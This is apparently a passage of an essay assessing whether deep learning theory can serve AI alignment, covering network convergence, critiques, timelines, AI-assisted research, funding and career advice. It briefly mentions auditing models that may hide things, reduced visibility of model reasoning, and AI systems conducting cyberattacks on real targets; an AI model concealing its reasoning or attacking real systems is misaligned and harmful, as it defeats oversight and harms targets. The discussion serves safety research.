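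The evidence that networks end up alike is more recent. Image generators built on transformers and on U-Nets, a kind of convolutional network, produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Language models and vision models also represent things more similarly as they improve, although this result depends on how researchers measure similarity. If networks do converge, a theory worked out for one is more likely to apply to others, including future ones.

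Simon and colleagues expect such a theory to help regulators, who find it hard to govern a technology that nobody can describe clearly. They also hope it will support interpretability research, which relies on untested assumptions, such as the idea that each feature corresponds to a direction in a network's activations. Their claim about interpretability is their most concrete one about safety, but so far interpretability has mostly helped theory rather than the reverse. Interpretability researchers found induction heads and the waves that networks use to do modular addition, and theorists then tried to explain them.

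Simon and colleagues answer the objection that decades of work have produced no theory by arguing that deep learning's success is recent, that far more researchers now study it, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. They answer the objection that language models are too complicated by arguing that a theory of one part, like μP, can be useful without explaining the whole. These are good defences of the science, but for alignment, a theory that needs several more decades may arrive after the systems it was supposed to make safe.

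### What do steam engines prove?

Simon and colleagues use steam engines to show that technology often comes before theory, and that the theory can then explain much more than the machine that prompted it. Thomas Newcomen's engine dates from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824.

Carnot's theory gave engineers something they could not get by tinkering. An engine that takes in heat at absolute temperature T_hot and releases it at T_cold can turn at most a fraction

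1 − T_cold/T_hot

of that heat into work. With steam at 100 °C and surroundings at 20 °C, the limit is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. Better valves cannot beat it, but hotter steam raises it. The nearest equivalent for neural networks is the limit that the number of training examples sets on how much a kernel can learn, which real networks escape by learning features.

The history of the steam engine shows that a theory can trail practice and still be valuable. It does not show that deep learning will get a theory comparable to Carnot's, because we remember the technologies that led to great theories and forget the rest. The precedent is also discouraging if alignment needs a theory soon, since Carnot's work came 112 years after Newcomen's engine.

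### The case against

*Quick Paper Review*, a LessWrong post, is a friendly but sceptical response to Simon and colleagues. The reviewer expects some theory to emerge but doubts that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer thinks the work has mainly produced more theory that explains known results, with the notable exception of μP and similar rules, which engineers could have found by experiment or derived from a toy model. After talking to deep learning engineers, the reviewer concluded that the academic theories had not helped them with language models.

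This is partly right, but it leaves out the strong advance predictions of signal propagation theory and the catapult model. A toy model does give μP's main rules, but nobody originally used one to find them.

The reviewer's complaint about ambition matters more for alignment. Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology. The reviewer replies that the theory offers no hope of understanding the algorithm inside any particular network, so it cannot be used to audit one rigorously. For example, an auditor checking whether a model is hiding something will learn little from a law about average loss.

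That objection applies to most of the theory, but not all of it. ARC's cumulant method analyses the weights of one specific network, and mean-field theory recovers the waves that networks use for modular addition, but neither can yet be used to audit a language model.

The reviewer also thinks simpler research has achieved more. Toy models of superposition led to sparse autoencoders, and at least one leading AI developer uses variants of them in production. The mathematics is far easier than that of Tensor Programs. A funder who mainly wants tools might therefore get more from simple models and experiments than from difficult theorems. Simon and colleagues would partly agree, since they advise newcomers to value insight over technical complexity.

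A few days later, the reviewer partly relented. The reviewer had credited μP to Greg Yang alone, overlooking the earlier papers on signal propagation by Poole, Schoenholz and others that Yang's work extended. This is a good reason to think better of the field, because a series of papers that build on one another and make confirmed predictions is more likely to continue than a single success, which could be a fluke. The reviewer still thinks the field is far from an established theory of why networks generalize or which features they learn.

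### Should theorists study data instead?

One commenter on the review concluded instead that the important complexity is probably in the data, since sophisticated theories of the learning process explain so little about leading language models. For example, writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows a principled way to work that out from only a loss function for each task.

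The reviewer was not persuaded, because the random-label experiments of 2016 had already shown that generalization depends on the data, and the newer theory's failures add little to that finding. The reviewer also argued that the learner matters, since not every system can learn from data. And if elaborate theories of learning have been of little use, it isn't obvious that a theory of data would be more useful.

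The struggles of learning theory support the commenter's view, but only weakly. Suppose we start out thinking that the data and the learning process are equally likely to be the main explanation for how deep learning behaves. We think theories of learning had a 90% chance of struggling this much if the main explanation is the data, and a 60% chance if it is the learning process. Their struggles should then raise our confidence in the data explanation only from 50% to 60%.

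A better reason to study data is that doing so has started to work. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated scaling exponents from text, but they also had to assume something about how networks learn. This supports Simon and colleagues' view that we need theories of both data and learning.

### How much time is there?

Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect the theory to solve in the next decade, such as predicting scaling exponents and defining what a feature is. AI capabilities are advancing much faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of the tasks AI models can complete, mostly in software, doubles about every 3.6 months. On new tasks with checkable answers, the best public models can do work that takes a skilled person about 27 hours. If the trend continued for another 18 months,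 this would double five times, to about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work.

The same organization, the evaluator METR, concludes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounts for most of the difference. The estimate is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

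Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how networks work, but now favours research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can rely less on reading it. Another is that the team has to investigate real misbehaviour, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

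Most infinite-width theory is further from application than the work these teams have cut back, so their reasons for the cuts apply to it even more strongly. However, Anthropic's team is keeping some basic science, including research on how models generalize, a central question for the theory.

Developers could also slow down. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. A release pause gives slow research more time only if companies also slow their internal development.

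Short timelines make a long project less valuable, but not worthless. Suppose a project needs ten years and has a 10% chance of success, and there is a 20% chance that AI systems will take at least ten years to become dangerous. The project then has a 2% chance of succeeding in time. If AI assistance cut the project to two years, and there was a 60% chance of having that long, the chance of succeeding in time would rise to 6%. The value of the theory therefore depends heavily on whether AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up AI development.

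### Could AI systems do the work?

AI systems are already good at some of this work. They have made rapid progress in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, and an OpenAI model found the counterexample that undermined one of ARC's proposed conjectures. They do worse when success is hard to define. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

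Research on learning theory needs both kinds of ability. A computer can check a proof or compare a predicted learning curve with a measured one, but it can't as easily judge whether a theorist has chosen the right approximation or whether the quantity in a theorem matters for safety. ARC, for example, has no formal definition of a "mechanistic" estimate, so it has no automatic test of whether an AI system has found a good one.

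Simon and colleagues respond to the suggestion that people should wait and leave the theory to AI systems. They argue that breakthroughs are more likely to come from human scientists working with AI, at least for a while, and that people will need a theory they can follow unless they trust AI systems to police themselves. The reviewer found this their weakest reply, mainly because it assumes the theory is already useful.

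Even without that assumption, the argument about oversight requires that people have time to check the results. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents produced. If AI systems produce theory at that rate, researchers will struggle to decide which results to trust.

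Human theorists can prepare for this by turning vague problems into ones that can be scored automatically. ARC's contest does this for random networks by measuring how far an estimate is from the true average, which anyone can check. A similar contest for trained networks would be closer to what safety requires, and AI systems could start on it immediately.

### Does the theory speed up AI development?

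Simon and colleagues want the theory to lead to better performance for the same computation, faster training and less tuning. These gains would also help developers build more capable models sooner, which worries people who think safety research needs more time.

The effect of a single result is probably small. For example, CompleteP's 11.8% compute saving over μP is equivalent to a 13% larger compute budget. If a developer's compute budget doubles every six months, the saving brings each model forward by about a month. Several such improvements would add up, and every developer who reads the papers would benefit. Anthropic takes this possibility seriously. Its stated reason for the redactions in METR's assessment was to remove confidential information that could speed up its competitors.

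If engineers would have found μP anyway, the theory also did less to speed up AI, because developers would have had the same savings a little later. How much further work would speed up AI depends on the topic. Better optimizers and scaling rules mainly make training cheaper. A method for estimating the probability of a catastrophic output has much less commercial use, although a developer could use the same mathematics to make other estimates more efficient.

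### Who already pays for it?

Academic funders support much of this work. Simon and colleagues mention a Simons collaboration on the physics of learning and neural computation, and an institute for AI and fundamental physics that the US National Science Foundation backs. Imbue, where Simon works, paid for the retreat where their own project began.

The AI safety community offers much less support. The reviewer thinks all but three or four independent safety research groups gave up on a theory of deep learning long ago. The remaining groups do have backers, such as the Alignment Project, which helped pay for ARC's work on cumulants.

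Safety funding makes the most difference where academic funders have little reason to pay. Physicists will probably keep refining learning curves for kernels without safety funding, but they are less likely to work on estimating how often a trained model would do something catastrophic.

### What should a funder do?

A safety funder has good reason to pay for some of this theory, but not for deep learning theory in general. The best projects would give safety researchers a number they need, would be unlikely to find other funding, and could show progress within a year or two. Extending cumulant methods to trained networks and testing whether μP improves forecasts of harmful behaviour in larger models both meet these conditions, but developing a new optimizer does not.

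The most important evidence would be a cumulant-style method that beats sampling on a trained network, even a small one. That would remove the main obstacle to ARC's plan and justify a much larger investment. If the best entries in ARC's contest are just cleverer forms of sampling, the funder should be more doubtful, because the contest uses random networks, which are easier to analyse than trained ones. A funder who expects dangerous systems within two years should already prefer monitoring and other work that can produce results by then.

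### What should an alignment team do?

Most teams should use the theory's existing tools rather than develop it further. They can use μP when comparing models of different sizes, and the empirical NTK when tracing misbehaviour to training data, without assuming that real networks are close to infinitely wide.

Alignment teams should decide whether to invest further by comparing the theory directly with other methods. If researchers used the NTK's eigenvectors to find a fault in a large model that sparse autoencoders and simpler methods had missed, a team would have reason to hire someone who understands the NTK. Another accurate prediction about a two-layer network should not change its plans.

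### What should a student learn?

The decision is different for a student, because the skills can be useful even if the theory is not. Simon and colleagues say that a student can start with undergraduate mathematics, some familiarity with deep learning and a desire to learn. They recommend running simple experiments often, finding collaborators, and trying several problems before settling on one. They also suggest learning statistical physics and random matrix theory, which apply to many problems involving large systems.

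The reviewer used to suggest computation in superposition or singular learning theory to young people who preferred mathematics to engineering, but after reading about signal propagation decided to recommend mean-field theory and Tensor Programs first. That is sensible advice for people who would enjoy the subject anyway, but those who mainly want to reduce AI risk soon should probably learn to run experiments on language models first, and pick up theory when a problem requires it.

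The job market is another reason not to specialize too narrowly. Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, and that its hiring managers increasingly value autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise. Anthropic is only one company, and an unusual one. But AI systems increasingly do long calculations well, so a student who can choose a good question and notice when a theory has failed is better placed than one who can only calculate.

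A five-year doctorate started now would end in 2031 or later, so a student should choose projects that produce something useful within months. If AI models begin to design evaluations that METR's staff want to use, judgment will also become a less safe specialty, and the student should reconsider.
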